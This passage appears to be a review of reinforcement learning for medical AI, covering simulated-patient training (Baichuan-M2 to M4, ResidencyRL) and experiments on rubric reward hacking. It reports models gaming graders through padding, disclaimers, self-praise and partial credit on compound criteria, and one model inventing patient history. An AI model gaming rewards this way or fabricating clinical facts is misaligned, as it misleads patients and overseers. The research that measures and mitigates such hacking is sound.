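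## Baichuan-M2 and ResidencyRL: rewards for whole consultations with simulated patients

CLR-voyance's model receives everything the hospital had recorded before the cut, so it never has to ask for information. A doctor seeing a new patient starts with little more than a complaint. The CRAFT-MD benchmark presents the same cases both as full descriptions and as conversations with a simulated patient. When Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) ran it on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in *ResidencyRL*, the model named the right diagnosis in 81.3% of cases when it read the full description, but in only 58.1% when it had to question the patient first.

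A rubric for a single reply can reward a sensible question, but it can't measure whether the question gets the patient to reveal the missing fact or whether the model uses the answer, because scoring stops before the patient responds.

A simulated patient is a second language model with a case file and instructions for playing the patient. The model in training questions the simulated patient, and a grader can then score the whole conversation along with the diagnosis and plan. GRPO compares several conversations with the same patient instead of several answers to one question.

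### Baichuan-M2's patients

*Baichuan-M2* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, September 2025) described an early system of this kind. Its patient scripts combine medical facts from de-identified records with a personality and a social background. For example, an extroverted patient asks about treatment unprompted, and a patient who is short of money resists expensive options.

When small models played the patient, they revealed facts that nobody had asked about, contradicted the script, and ended conversations too early or not at all. The team therefore split the role into three components. One writes a reply in character, another checks it against the script, and a third decides whether the conversation is over.

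Simulated patients with more personality also tended to be less reliable. When the team added psychological details to the instructions for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, it followed the medical record less closely and disclosed more irrelevant private information. The three-part simulator handled this trade-off better.

### Criteria written as the conversation unfolds

A fixed rubric can't cover every turn a conversation might take, so the team trained a model to write criteria for the current point in the conversation. Medical experts first chose the qualities to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, logical questioning, and communication and empathy. Language models drafted criteria, and clinicians selected the ones that suited each case and gave them weights from −10 to +10. Language models then expanded these examples into a larger training set for the criteria-writing model.

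The team compared the generator with clinicians on 100 cases. For each case, experts picked the best criteria from a list of model-written candidates, and the generator wrote its own. In a comparison by GPT-4.1, the two sets were 92.7% consistent. This is a lenient test, because two criteria counted as consistent if they assessed the same dimension. If the dimensions are as broad as "logical questioning", a criterion on asking about allergies could match one on asking when the pain began. The comparison also didn't include the criteria's weights.

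Baichuan-M2 started as Qwen2.5-32B. It learned from medical texts and about two million worked examples, then went through three stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage rewarded correct answers to questions with a definite answer, the second used rubrics to score single replies, and the third used the simulated patients.

In the second stage, when prompted to check whether a reply conformed to a negative criterion, the grader often judged whether the reply was good instead of whether the fault was present. Separate prompts for positive and negative criteria made its grading more reliable. The team also added a bonus for brevity, equal to 4 divided by the square root of the reply's length in tokens. The bonus is 0.13 for a 1,000-token reply and 0.09 for a 2,000-token reply. It applies only to high-scoring replies, and only when the whole group is already scoring well, so the model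 can't gain reward by giving short, poor answers.

Even the third stage rewards individual replies rather than a whole consultation. After each exchange with the patient, the training program takes a slice of the dialogue, the generator writes criteria for it, and the model receives a reward for its next reply. Short slices limit the damage when the simulator repeats itself or swaps roles with the doctor. But a question that becomes useful ten turns later is rewarded only if the generator's criteria already give credit for asking it. The team left training on complete sessions for future work.

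Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, where only GPT-5 did better at the time. Medical experts also compared its answers with those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. The experts preferred Baichuan-M2 in 67% of evaluations for communication. It also led on treatment and safety, but by a narrower margin, and was preferred in 37% and 34% of evaluations. Neither test has the model interview a patient, so neither shows whether the simulated consultations improved its history-taking.

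### What changed in Baichuan-M3 and M4

The next version, from February 2026, uses simpler patients that mostly just answer questions. According to *Baichuan-M3*, patients who took the initiative had made the simulations unstable and hard to reproduce. In a quarter of the training cases, the model joins midway through the consultation, after the patient has asked a question such as how serious the illness is. The model has to answer and then resume its own questions.

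Four stages of the consultation now have separate rewards: taking the history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, and making the diagnosis. The conversation moves to the next stage only if the previous one was good enough.

The team also changed how turns share the credit. Ordinary GRPO would reinforce a repeated question along with the rest of a good consultation. The new method multiplies the consultation's reward *R* by a factor γ for each turn *j*, and compares the result with the group's unpenalized rewards:

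$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose a consultation scores 0.7 in a group with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Turn | Factor γ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1 | +1.0 |
| Stiff wording | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Repeats a question | 0.1 | −5.3 |

Training therefore strongly discourages the repeated question while still encouraging the rest of the consultation. In the team's experiments, giving one reward for the whole conversation raised the rubric score but increased repetition. Deducting points from the whole conversation for repetition fixed that but made the questioning disjointed. Penalizing only the repetitive turn reduced repetition and kept the questioning coherent.

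Baichuan-M2's criteria for health advice came from the question alone. This made them predictable, and the model learned to pad its answers and use defensive templates. For M3, the criteria also depend on the model's own answers. A language model searches high-scoring answers for hidden faults and drafts new criteria, which human experts check. The team retires a criterion once the model has stopped violating it.

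Baichuan-M3 scored 44.4 on HealthBench Hard, almost 10 points more than Baichuan-M2. But M3 has 235 billion parameters and M2 has 32 billion, so the gain can't be credited to the new rewards alone. On ScanBench, Baichuan's own test of 303 simulated consultations, M3 scored 74.9 for history-taking. GPT-5.2 scored 62.5, and experienced hospital physicians scored more than 20 points below M3. The score measures how much of each case's checklist, about 29 items long, is covered by the questions asked. Physicians are used to asking only what they need, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean they took a bad history.

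*Baichuan-M4* (June 2026) extends the approach from single consultations to continuous care. The system keeps a long-term memory of each patient, and its reinforcement learning runs in the same software environment as the deployed product.

### ResidencyRL's difficult patients

In August 2026, Liévin and colleagues at Google went further and trained a model on complete consultations, with one reward at the end of each. They started from Gemini 3.5 Flash and used about 57,000 invented cases, which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from an existing collection of diseases and symptoms. An independent model call checked the cases for medical errors.

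One simulated patient, Wendi, is a polite but terse 33-year-old with swollen lips. Two weeks ago she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause this kind of swelling. If the doctor asks about medicines, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill". She names the drug only if the doctor asks specifically for its name or class. In the published conversation, the trained agent asks, identifies the reaction, and recommends that she stop the drug and go to an emergency department.

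About 5,000 of the cases hide a decisive fact in this way. Another 2,583, only 2% of the training mixture, test safety. In some of these, a patient with a dangerous condition plays down the symptoms, blames something harmless and resists going to hospital. The patient gives in after one direct question at the mildest level, but at the hardest keeps up the deception for several turns and stops only if the agent is both persistent and empathetic.

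A conversation can run to 60 turns, with up to eight further actions through software tools. The agent uses these actions to read the patient's chart, submit a main diagnosis and a ranked list of alternatives, set the urgency, and file a management plan. It also writes a summary for the patient and a clinical note before ending the encounter. In practice, consultations are much shorter because the reward starts falling at 30 turns. Their median length grew from about 18 turns to 23 during training.

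### How the reward adds up

Gemini 3.1 Pro grades each consultation in eight separate calls, with the case file as a reference. It rates nearly every item from 1 to 5, and the training code rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = 3 \times (\text{weighted average of six parts}) - \text{penalties}$$

| Part | Weight | Maximum points | What the grader rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 3/9 | 1.00 | Urgency, tests, treatment, follow-up, safety, overall quality |
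| Diagnosis | 2/9 | 0.67 | The submitted diagnoses against the true one |
| History-taking | 1/9 | 0.33 | Social history, medicines and past illnesses, symptoms, exposures |
| Communication | 1/9 | 0.33 | Building a relationship, gathering information, responding to emotions |
| Documentation | 1/9 | 0.33 | Nine qualities of the clinical note, such as accuracy |
| Style | 1/9 | 0.33 | Natural questioning, no repeated questions, a proper ending |

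Safety enters mainly through the penalties. The last three in this table apply only to the safety cases.

| Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Harmful or contraindicated advice | 3 |
| Invented patient information | 2 |
| Telling the patient the internal management plan | 2 |
| Other safety problem | 1 |
| Missed red flag (a sign of a dangerous condition) | 3 |
| Urgency set too low | 3 |
| Missed critical question | 2 |

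The agent also loses 0.5 for each badly formatted action and 0.5 for failing to end the encounter. The length penalty rises from 0.1 at 30 turns to 1.0 at 40. Without it, the agent works through exhaustive lists of symptoms.

Suppose a consultation scores 0.75 for diagnosis, 0.8 for management, 0.9 for documentation, 0.75 for style, and 0.5 each for history-taking and communication. The weighted average is 0.73, which gives a reward of 2.18. If the clinical note includes an illness the patient never mentioned, the reward drops to 0.18.

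The total penalty can't exceed 3, so an agent that has already missed a red flag gets no further penalty for also prescribing something dangerous. With a higher cap, the second error would increase the penalty.

### Empathy and bedside manner

Both projects reward empathy, but in different ways. Baichuan-M2's generator can write criteria on communication and empathy for a particular moment and weight them to suit the case. Some of its simulated patients also have personalities that make them more sensitive to tone and less likely to accept treatment from a brusque doctor.

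ResidencyRL gives responding to emotions a small, fixed weight. It is one of three equal items under communication, so it contributes at most 0.11 of the 3 points. Moving up one level on its five-point scale adds 0.028, compared with 0.167 for one level of diagnostic quality. Repeating a question subtracts 0.083, as much as three levels of emotional responsiveness add.

The agent's average rating for responding to emotions still rose, from 2.63 to 3.06 in routine cases and from 2.74 to 3.57 in the safety cases. On the rubric, a 3 means professional but formulaic. These gains may have come partly from other items that reward natural conversation.

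### Results on new simulated cases

Liévin and colleagues tested the agent on 200 routine cases and 200 safety cases that it hadn't seen in training. These are the results for the safety cases:

| Measure | Base model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis rated at least 4 out of 5 | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Contraindicated action | 21.5% | 16.5% |
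| Urgency set too low | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The number of cases with a missed red flag fell from 91 to 63, or by 31%. This is a useful improvement, but the trained agent still missed a red flag in nearly a third of the cases. In routine cases, diagnostic accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%.

The test used the same case generator and grading rubric as training. Liévin and colleagues accept that the test mainly shows the agent learned the behavior the reward scored, and they treat tests outside the training environment as their main evidence.

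They also tested whether good examples could replace training. With five of the highest-scoring training conversations in its prompt, the untrained model took fuller histories and wrote better plans, but its diagnostic accuracy did not improve. Its history-taking score rose from 0.40 to 0.52, about halfway to the trained agent's 0.62.

### What physicians preferred

Clinicians designed new cases for the blinded comparison. Both models used the same specialist software, which Google had tuned for the base model. A panel of board-certified physicians read pairs of complete consultations from 100 cases. Liévin and colleagues don't report the size of the panel. They excluded three cases because the simulated patients behaved inconsistently, leaving 97.

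The physicians rated their preference on a five-point scale for eight qualities. They preferred the trained agent overall in 87.6% of cases and the base model in 10.3%. The trained agent's lead was largest on the completeness of its questioning (preferred in 90.7%) and smaller on the management plan (75.3%) and diagnosis (66.0%). Several qualities produced many ties:

| Quality | Trained agent better | Base model better | Tie |
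|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the plan | 42.3% | 3.1% | 54.6% |
| Natural conversation | 47.4% | 3.1% | 49.5% |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | 8.2% | 61.9% |

This is strong evidence that the training improved the consultations, since the physicians used neither the training rubric nor its grader. But the results include only one rating per case, so they don't show how often two physicians would agree. They also don't show how the agent compares with a human doctor.

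Thorough questioning can also delay urgent care. In one case, a man reported two episodes that morning in which he couldn't speak properly, a warning sign of stroke. The base model stopped after five exchanges and then invented a medical history for its note. The trained agent asked about risk factors for around ten turns before sending him to hospital. The reviewing physician preferred the trained agent's history and plan, but questioned whether an agent should gather more information in such an emergency or send the patient to hospital immediately.

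### Transfer to other tests

AMIE is Google's research system for medical conversations, and its benchmark follows simulated patients over three visits. AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD come from outside the project and use different simulated patients.

| Test | Measure | Base model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, 120 cases | Management reasoning | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| AMIE | Patient communication | 83.7% | 92.2% |
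| AMIE | Diagnosis and management | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| AgentClinic, 215 exam-style cases | Correct diagnosis | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| AgentClinic, 200 hospital cases | Correct diagnosis | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| CRAFT-MD, full description | Correct diagnosis | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| CRAFT-MD, after questioning | Correct diagnosis | 58.1% | 62.8% |

The agent improved significantly in all of AMIE's six categories except diagnosis and management. The gains on AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD were not statistically significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded both the AMIE cases and the training conversations, so the clearest gains in the automatic evaluations were measured with the same grader used to train the agent.

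The CRAFT-MD results also cast some doubt on the claim that the agent mainly learned to gather information. Its accuracy rose by 4.7 points when it had to ask questions and by 3.2 points when it received the full description, so the gap between the two conditions narrowed only from 23.2 points to 21.7.

The agent also did better than the base model on 300 cancer cases, although it wasn't trained on any. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the agent's consultations higher overall in 42.9% of cases and lower in 18.6%. Oncologists who reviewed 100 of the cases found the agent's histories more targeted, but noted that it often asked several questions at once, which could overwhelm someone facing a possible cancer diagnosis.

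### Where simulated patients fall short

A text conversation leaves out much of what a doctor relies on, including the physical examination and the patient's tone of voice and facial expression. ResidencyRL's agent can order tests and treatment, but it never receives the results or any information about whether the patient got better. All the simulated patients speak English and live in the United States. The grader can assess whether a sentence sounds kind, but the simulation can't show whether it would reassure a real patient.

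A model can also learn habits that work only with simulated patients. The compound questions that the oncologists complained about may be an example. ResidencyRL's patients are supposed to answer only the first of several questions, which would discourage asking them together. But in the published conversation with Wendi, the simulated patient repeatedly answers both parts of a double question. The base model also asks compound questions, so training may not have created the habit, but training with patients like Wendi would do little to remove it.

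Persistence could cause similar problems. In training, the agent meets many patients who are hiding something important, and asking again often helps. In one evaluation case, it asked a woman demanding abdominal surgery about pregnancy and repeated the question after she dismissed it. A reviewing physician praised this, and persisting was probably right in that case. But a real patient who feels interrogated can leave, whereas in ResidencyRL the agent decides when the conversation ends.

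The risk is greater because the simulated patient and the agent both started as Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent may learn phrasings that work better on Gemini than on people. Training with patients played by several unrelated models would make this less likely, and testing with human actors would show whether it had happened. The physicians judged 99 of the 100 cases realistic, which suggests the conversations read plausibly but doesn't show that real patients would have given the same answers.

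Liévin and colleagues consider it an open question whether skills learned in simulation carry over to real care. They call for tests with human actors and for prospective studies that follow real patients from the start of their care. Google has already run a feasibility study of AMIE with real patients in a primary care clinic, so a trial of ResidencyRL's agent should be practical.

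## Experiments in which the score rose and the answers got worse

A questioning habit that works only on simulated patients would be a form of reward hacking. Rubric rewards for single replies carry the same risk, and two experiments from 2026 measured it. In both, training small models on medical rubrics raised their rubric scores. But other language models, judging the answers in a different way, mostly preferred those of the untrained model. One team attributes this to mistakes by the grader and gaps in the rubric, the other to the weighted sum that turns the grader's verdicts into a reward.

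Both teams used RubricHub, a public collection of model-written rubrics. Its medical rubrics average more than 25 criteria per question, over twice HealthBench's typical 11, and almost all the criteria carry positive points.

### Checking the grader against a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions in two runs that differed only in the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which also graded the answers in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The strong grader was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria, and the strong grader on 92.1%.

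Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited, meaning those it marked as met now but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these that the panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the grader newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject eight of them, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because one panel vote in favour is enough to clear a criterion.

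| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3 (step 200) | 31.9 (step 350) |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak grader, the medical exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

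The rate could rise partly because real progress slows, so the grader's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But the HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader and different rubrics, show that some of the damage was real. The model trained with the weak grader lost about a fifth of its HealthBench improvement between steps 200 and 450, while its training reward kept rising. It still finished well above its starting point, so on this measure training with a weak grader was better than no training.

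### What the graders got wrong

The team had GPT-5.4 describe why each of the 53,447 criteria was wrongly credited, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples in this table are illustrative and use the earlier question about a child's cold medicine.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Warns that both products contain acetaminophen and that too much harms the liver | Only the first warning |
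| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Says not to give both | Advice to compare the labels |
| Accepting a related topic or idea | 29.4% | Gives the dosing interval | A reminder that correct dosing matters |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions. The proportions also hardly changed during training.

Clearer instructions probably won't fix this, because the grading prompt already included an instruction to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it. Splitting compound criteria is more promising, because about a third of the errors involved a criterion with two requirements, only one of which the answer met.

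### A warning sign that needs no grader

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when training had stopped helping. They put the rubric in the prompt and had the model in training write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated the probability that the same model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

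$$\Delta = \text{mean log-probability per token without the rubric} - \text{mean with the rubric}$$

The difference, Δ, is normally negative, because seeing the rubric makes answers that follow it more likely. As the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric, Δ moves towards zero. With the weak grader, Δ stalled or reversed partway through training, and with the strong grader it kept improving. In every run, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it was no use for deciding when to stop.

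Stopping training on time would have gained little, though. In the medical runs with the weak grader, the last checkpoints scored about 0.5 to 1.8 points below the best ones on the panel's measure. The warning sign also can't reveal a faulty rubric, because it is useful only if following the rubric is desirable.

### A strong grader and an incomplete rubric

To test the rubric itself, the team had the panel compare answers from the model trained with the strong grader against the base model's answers to 500 medical questions. The panel judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it. It picked a winner both times for 432 questions.

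| | Without the rubric: base model better | Without the rubric: trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| **With the rubric: base model better** | 51 | 8 |
| **With the rubric: trained model better** | 304 | 69 |

The same three judges preferred the trained model on 373 questions when they used the rubric and the base model on 355 when they didn't. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

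| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions to the judges probably widened the gap. They listed conciseness as one of five qualities and said that an answer with many items, several of them wrong, should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. Clinicians might weigh these qualities differently. The surgeons who compared CLR-voyance's answers almost always chose the longer one.

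The loss of factual correctness is harder to dismiss. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more incorrect claims. For a given question, versions of the model that met more of the content criteria made more incorrect claims, but the proportion of their claims that were incorrect was no higher. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

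Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the answers got worse as the score rose because the rubrics were unbalanced. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carry 90.2% of the weight, and criteria against errors or unwanted content carry only 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the criteria for included content, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the criteria against errors or unwanted content, down from 51.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a health professional, which a model can add to almost any answer.

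This explanation fits the evidence, but the team didn't test it by training on a more balanced rubric. Writing one would be difficult because language models have so far been poor at writing criteria for harm.

### Blaming the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same pattern of rising scores and worsening answers, but attributes it to the way the verdicts are added up. Under a weighted sum, a model can miss the most important point and recover the lost score with several easy ones.

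The team trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the answers on two parts of HealthBench, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

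In one test conversation, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two consensus criteria that applied. One of them is that a referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

Before any training, the team also measured the incentive by editing the base model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recording how the reward changed. The last column shows results for ProRubric, the team's remedy, which groups the criteria.

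| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice changed the reward no more than rewording did. An answer would score higher if it dropped its key advice and added one medical term.

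### The controls

The team repeated the training with other possible causes changed and the weighted sum kept.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Critical criteria given triple weight | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Strong penalty for drifting from the base model | 28.4 | 49.3 |

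Shortening the answers hardly improved them. They were 42% shorter than with the ordinary weighted sum but still more than twice as long as the base model's, so length may still partly explain why the answers got worse. The changed weights also gave duplicate and formatting criteria zero weight and penalized needless tests, with no benefit. The drift penalty protected appropriateness mostly by preventing the model from learning much.

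The training data don't seem to be the cause either. When the team trained another copy of Qwen3-4B to imitate RubricHub's example answers, that model's appropriateness rose to 66.3.

To check the evaluation, the team had GPT-5.6-luna score the same answers, and it ranked the models in nearly the same order. But the size of the decline depends heavily on the judge. With Doubao-lite, which is related to the training grader, appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1.

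These checks concern only the judge used for testing. All the reinforcement learning runs with a rubric reward used the same training grader, so its mistakes could still be part of the cause. There is some sign of this, as the share of positive consensus criteria on which Doubao-lite passed the answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it rose from 27.5% before training to about 45% after. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of widening gap with their weak grader.

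### Groups that count only when every criterion holds

ProRubric sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\text{points of the groups in which every criterion holds}}{\text{points of all groups}}$$

A language model forms the groups once, before training, and rewrites each one as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause naming something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

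For the two answers about a child's cold medicine, suppose group 1 contains the first two criteria: warning that both products contain acetaminophen and asking about earlier doses. Group 2 contains the other four: advice not to give both products, the dosing interval, fluids, and when to call a doctor. Answer A meets both criteria in group 1 and keeps its 10 points out of 30. Answer B misses one criterion in each group and gets no points.

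The result depends on how the groups are drawn, though. It would be just as reasonable to put "says not to give both" in group 1, with the other safety warning:

| | Weighted sum | Groups as above | "Says not to give both" in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last column, answer B wins again even though it gives neither warning.

Grouping also rewards the model most for completing groups that it has nearly completed. Under the weighted sum, learning to meet one more criterion always adds 5/30, or 0.17. In the original group 2, the gain depends on how often the model meets the other three criteria. If it meets each of them half the time, independently, the fourth adds 20/30 × 0.5³, or 0.08. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the fourth adds 0.49.

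Points from one group can still make up for points lost in another. An answer that completes the original group 2 but never mentions the shared ingredient earns 0.67, twice as much as answer A. The same is true of ProRubric's real rubrics. One, for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, combines 32 criteria into four groups. Recognizing the emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that doesn't send the user for urgent care can still earn 0.75.

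### How much the grouping helped

The team compared ProRubric with several variants on the same medical questions.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups with the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| All criteria in a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One holistic score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
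| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the weighted sum causes some of the harm. But scoring the whole checklist holistically did as well as ProRubric and needs no groups. Gunjal and colleagues had already found in 2025 that this method, implicit aggregation, worked better than the sum.

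The last row supports the rival explanation. The added criterion requires the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It has the same weight as an average ProRubric group, and adding it to the ordinary sum helped almost as much as grouping did. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't count it as part of its method because it closely resembles what the consensus criteria test. The result still suggests Mahmoud and colleagues were right about gaps in the rubric. The two explanations are compatible, and combining grouping with the added criterion raised appropriateness to 43.1.

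None of these rewards restored the base model's 54.1. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. Imitating RubricHub's example answers gave much better appropriateness than ProRubric and about the same coverage. However, imitation lowered accuracy on the MedQA exam questions by 5.7 points, while ProRubric hardly changed it. A developer who has good example answers should probably try imitation first.

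ProRubric's grader also returns one verdict for each group of criteria, so it has to notice when a single requirement is missing. Graders are poor at this, and their most common error in Mahmoud and colleagues' data was accepting a compound criterion when only part of it was met. It would be safer to have the grader judge each criterion separately and let a program check whether every criterion in the group was met.

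Language models did all the grading in both experiments, and no clinicians judged the trained models' answers. In comparisons made without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna chose the base model's answer over ProRubric's in 80% of the decided cases, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in only 33%, so it is unclear whether training with ProRubric made the answers better or worse overall.

### Planting a bias on purpose

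In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which weakness in the reward a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known weakness. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the ordinary rubric score separately.

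| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which hacking began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Blessing phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The model trained with the self-praise bonus scored lower than the untrained model, which scored 42.8. A fourth bonus, which rewarded a particular layout, did not lead to reward hacking on HealthBench.

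The model found features sooner if they already tended to occur in good answers. Early in training, blessing phrases were about as common in good answers as in poor ones, while self-praise was much more common in poor ones. This is worrying for medical rubrics because length and disclaimers often accompany good answers.

The team also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began. The agent has access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bonus. On the three medical runs with hacking, its best version was off by five to seven steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in all three. Hacking is harder to detect in real training, where a model can exploit several weaknesses at once and few of them add as much as 0.5 to the score.

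### Rewards that taught format

Some rewards change only the form of an answer. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A second model used the checklist, without the image, to decide whether a sentence from a radiology report was true. The first model earned 1 point if that decision matched the label taken from the report.

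In the first version, a badly formatted checklist always earned zero. After 70 steps, invalid checklists had fallen from 8.4% to 0.4% and the model listed all 12 findings, but the team detected no improvement in the verdicts. In 17% of the groups, the rewards had differed only because some checklists were invalid, so the model could learn only formatting from those groups. The team then repaired the format automatically before grading and later raised the learning rate. With both changes, the checklists became better at separating true sentences from false ones. Adding a penalty for unmentioned findings made every checklist complete but produced no further detectable improvement. It is therefore better to repair simple formatting errors before grading, so that differences in reward depend on the medical content.

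*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) addresses models that skip the reasoning on multiple-choice medical questions. Its reward subtracts points if the reasoning section resembles a phrase such as "the correct answer is", or if the model writes too much before that section. On MedQA, the penalties cut the rate of violations from 23% to 5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 11% to 6% for Llama-3.2-3B. On a second set of health questions, Llama's violation rate rose from 32% to 36% and its accuracy fell from 20% to 15%.

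Each test used only 200 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The team also counted violations with the same kind of checks that the penalties use, so a lower count shows only that the model avoided the listed patterns. It could still make up its reasoning after choosing an answer.

### Other ways to combine criteria

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train on one of HealthBench's five axes at a time, for example completeness first and accuracy next, instead of combining the axes in a weighted sum. Alternating scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher than the weighted sum for four sizes of Qwen3.

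The paper's explanation for the gain is that averaging the axes makes the answers' rewards more alike, which weakens the training signal. The variance within a group was 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate axes. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels a simple difference in scale, so the gain probably has another cause. The main results also rely only on judgements made with the rubric, so they don't show whether the method reduces reward hacking.

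Other proposals change which criteria count. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mentions two. One drops criteria at random during training, and the other withholds credit for a criterion until the answer has met its prerequisites. The second could stop an answer that recommends the wrong drug from earning points for a dosing interval, but someone has to record which criteria depend on which.

Changing the weights is the simplest option, but Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a criterion's influence depends on both its weight and how well the grader separates answers that meet the criterion from those that don't. When the grader's verdict is either met or not met, this separation is the pass rate for answers that meet the criterion minus the pass rate for answers that don't.

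The HealthBench data on factual errors give a medical example. The grader, GPT-4.1, passed 93.5% of answers when both physicians found no error and 54.5% when both found one. The expected reward for an error-free answer was therefore higher by only 39% of the criterion's points. A perfectly graded criterion with the same weight would have more than twice the influence.

Raising the weight of the accuracy criterion would also magnify the grader's mistakes. Fan and colleagues tried a similar correction on general, non-medical data, rescaling the scores so that every criterion had equal influence. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though they used the true labels to rescale. Limiting how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers worked better. For medical accuracy, it would be better to improve the grader so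 that it catches more of the errors than to increase the weight.

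## How closely automatic grading matches clinicians

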